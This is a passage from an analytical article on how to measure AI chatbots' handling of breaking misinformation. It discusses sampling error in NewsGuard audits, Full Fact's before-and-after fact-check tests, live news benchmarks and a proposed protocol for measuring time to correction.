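where m is the number of answers per claim and ρ measures how similar the results for the same claim are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different claims) to 1 (identical). The margin grows by the square root of the design effect. With three prompts per claim and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the margin rises from 17 points to 24. If all three prompts always gave the same result, the margin would be 30 points, as if NewsGuard had asked only 10 questions.

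The same problem affects the overall rate. With 300 independent answers, the margin of error at 35% would be about 5 points. But all 10 chatbots are tested on the same 10 claims, so there are 30 answers per claim. If the correlation between answers to the same claim (ρ) is 0.2, the design effect is 6.8 and the margin grows to 14 points. The 17-point rise between the two August audits would then have a margin of about 18 points.

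The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but chatbots do tend to fail on the same claims. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military cargo planes to Iran. Talbot and Olson report that six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact six days after it appeared, about twice the average rate that month. Established newspapers, including the Telegraph, had also carried the story, so favoring reputable sources would not have been enough to prevent the error.

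Adding claims reduces the margin of error more than adding prompts or chatbots does. If the rate is 35%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 350 independent claims, which would take almost three years to collect at 10 a month.

### Before and after a fact-check

NewsGuard tests claims in the month they spread, and warns in its methodology that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots start citing new debunks. The charity Full Fact tried to observe this change. In February 2026, it began asking chatbots about claims just before it published its fact-checks, and again afterwards. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask, and Full Fact put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT.

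The charity identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Its published list has 33 entries from before the fact-checks appeared and six from afterwards, and some entries cover several chatbots. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 involve pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted an AI-generated picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real.

Some errors disappeared once the fact-check was online. All the chatbots that had accepted the Ryanair picture later gave correct answers. In other cases, the new answers cited Full Fact's article, which is good evidence that the article caused the correction.

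Five of the six later entries are errors that persisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, kept falsely denying that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was real, saying it was AI-generated. The sixth is a new error. Grok had falsely attributed a criticism of the United Kingdom to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it corrected this but falsely denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

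Full Fact didn't publish the number of claims or answers it tested, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Errors on 33 claims would be alarming if it tested 40, but much less so if it tested 400. The drop from 33 entries to six suggests that most errors went away, but the list doesn't show how many questions Full Fact asked a second time.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI told Full Fact that testing through an API, the interface software developers use, doesn't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. It also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. The links matter because many of the errors concerned images and videos, and a chatbot that can't open a link has to answer without access to what the post shows.

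Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and that the claims "were consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when published fact-checks were available, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered before then. The age of the models explains only part of the problem, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, appears in seven of the 33 earlier entries and two of the six later ones.

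A chatbot can also change its answer by chance, so asking it once before a fact-check is published and once afterwards can't show how much difference the fact-check made. Full Fact has since started a project that could help to measure this variation. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for accuracy, consistency and timeliness. The questions covered subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots never repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects, but they sometimes gave outdated information as current. Asking about a new rumor several times before and after a fact-check would similarly separate corrections from chance changes.

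### Tests built from the day's news

Live benchmarks use new questions or update the answers to existing ones. RealTime QA, published in 2023, took new questions from news quizzes each week, and the best systems with search scored roughly 70% to 80%. FreshQA, published in 2024, kept a list of questions, some with false premises, and updated the answers.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger live test. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, the researchers collected BBC stories in six languages and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per language. Six chatbots with web search answered the resulting 2,100 questions, typically within a day of the story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0%. Gemini's lead over Grok is too small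 to mean much, especially since Gemini also wrote the questions.

Without search, the chatbots still answered 51% to 61% of the questions correctly, though the events came after their training cutoffs. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, but the models could probably rule out implausible ones. In a separate test on one day's questions, removing the options lowered scores by 16 to 17 points on average. A live test therefore needs a run without search to show how much a model can infer from the question alone.

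Suzgun and colleagues also took questions from four days of American and Canadian news and changed one detail in each to create a false premise. Four chatbots scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions but 19% to 70% on the altered ones. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) compares how often three of these chatbots pointed out the false premise with how often their final answer was correct.

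| Chatbot | Pointed out the false premise | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |

Grok's search often found the real facts even when Grok didn't recognize that the question was wrong. Grok would rank last of the three on a test that measured only detection, but first on one that measured only final answers. GPT-5 scored lowest on final answers, at 19%.

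Asking accurate and altered questions about the same kind of news is a good way to check for both errors. However, the altered details were invented for the test, so there were no rumor posts or copied articles about them to mislead a search.

The scores also depend on which sites a chatbot can use. The BBC restricts AI companies from copying its pages, and Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers while Claude never did. Testing only in English would have missed the lower accuracy in Hindi, which averaged 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. This was largely because searches often led to English pages with different details.

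Suzgun and colleagues tested each story while it was new, so their results don't show how answers change as a claim ages. Other tests have included older claims but haven't followed the same claims over time. EchoMist compared claims from different years, while NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) combined narratives from an eight-month period.

### A protocol for comparing the remedies

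A fair comparison would follow the same claims from their first hours until after the next model update. It could work like this:

1. Record claims as they start to spread, before anyone knows whether they are true, and group them by the week in which they first appeared.
2. Match each claim that turns out to be false with a real event of the same kind from the same week.
3. Write several questions about each claim, some asking whether it is true and others assuming that it is.
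4. Ask the questions within six hours of the claim's appearance, then after a day, a week and four weeks, and again after the next model update.
5. Each time, test the assistant with and without each remedy, start a new conversation for every question, and save the model version and any search results.
6. Sort the answers into those that accept the claim, deny it or say that it is unconfirmed, and report the results separately for each age.

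Choosing claims before anyone has settled them avoids a bias in fact-check archives, which contain mostly falsehoods. The test should keep claims that are never settled, because confidently accepting or denying them is also an error. Testers shouldn't ask the assistant to rate a claim's credibility first, since the question alone can change what it does.

Each false claim should be matched with a true event that is similar in scale and press coverage as well as subject. For example, a false rumor that Hartley's recalled its baby formula should be paired with a real recall by a chain of similar size that received similar coverage. If the true events were all front-page news and the rumors were all local, an assistant could score well just by believing whatever has the most coverage. Writing the opposite of each false claim isn't enough, because "Hartley's has not recalled its formula" doesn't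 test whether the assistant will deny a real recall.

The correct answers also need dates. Suppose the Hartley's rumor starts on March 2 and the company denies it on March 4. On March 3, the right answer is that nobody has confirmed a recall. By March 5, the right answer is that the company has announced no recall. A single answer key written in April would unfairly penalize an assistant for being honest about the uncertainty on March 3.

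### What each test must hold fixed

As a false claim ages, fact-checkers publish their findings, search engines index new pages and companies replace their models. Testers can measure how much a remedy helps only if they change one of these factors at a time.

| Remedy | What changes | What stays the same | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | The weights | Questions and prompt, with search off | Claims from after both models' cutoffs |
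| Retrieval | Search on or off, or the date of the search results | Weights, questions and prompt | Saved results from the claim's first day |
| A skeptical prompt | The instruction | Weights, questions and search results | An unrelated instruction of similar length |
| Skepticism training | The training examples | The starting model, questions and search results | The same amount of training on ordinary examples |

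A control is important when comparing an old model with its update, because a new commercial model usually differs from the old one in more than its knowledge. Suppose the old model accepts 40% of false claims from between the two cutoffs and the new one accepts 22%. On claims from after both cutoffs, the rate falls from 40% to 34%. The new model can't have learned about these claims in training, so this 6-point drop reflects a general improvement. Newer knowledge would then account for about 12 of the 18 points on the earlier claims, provided the two groups of claims are similar.

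Saved search results help separate the effects of updating from those of retrieval. The next table gives invented rates of false acceptance for one set of claims.

| | Search results from day 1 | Search results from week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 40% | 15% |
| New weights | 25% | 12% |

Newer search results lower the rate by 25 points with the old weights, and new weights lower it by 15 points with the first day's search results. Together they lower it by 28 points, less than the sum of 40, because learning a correction in training helps less when the model can find it online. Testing only the old model on day 1 and the new model in week 4 would show the 28-point improvement, but not how much came from the new weights and how much from the newer search results.

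To replay old search results, testers need to control what the model receives, which usually means using an API. OpenAI's objection would then apply, because the test would measure the model and not the product people use. Testers should therefore also ask the ordinary app a smaller set of questions and report those results separately.

Researchers need fewer claims to compare remedies if they test every remedy on the same ones, because each remedy then faces the same mix of easy and hard claims. They can publish the questions after the test, but later models may learn from them. The old set is still useful for testing whether an update taught a model about those claims, but researchers need a new set to measure how a new model handles unfamiliar rumors.

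### Time to correction

An assistant that repeats a rumor the day it appears may do little lasting harm if it stops the next morning. Time to correction is the delay between a false claim's appearance and the assistant starting to answer correctly. It consists of the time until someone publishes reliable evidence and the time from then until the assistant uses it. Developers can shorten the second part with better search or faster updates, but the first depends mostly on reporters, fact-checkers and the organizations involved.

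An assistant's answers vary by chance, so one correct reply isn't enough to show that an error has been corrected. A tester might require four correct answers out of five, and the same result at the next test. This would also catch cases like Grok's answers about Mamdani, where fixing one error introduced another.

The scheduled tests give only a range for each delay. Suppose an assistant initially accepts 10 false claims. It corrects three by the one-day test, three more by the one-week test and another two by the four-week test, leaving two uncorrected. The median time to correction is then between one day and one week. The average for the eight corrected claims is 10 days if each correction is dated to the test that found it. That average leaves out the two uncorrected claims, which are the worst cases. By the same method, an assistant that corrected three claims within a day and never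 corrected the other seven would average one day.

The same measure works for false denials. ChatGPT took at most about two days to correct its denial of Nicolás Maduro's capture, if Wired and the Tow Center used the same version.
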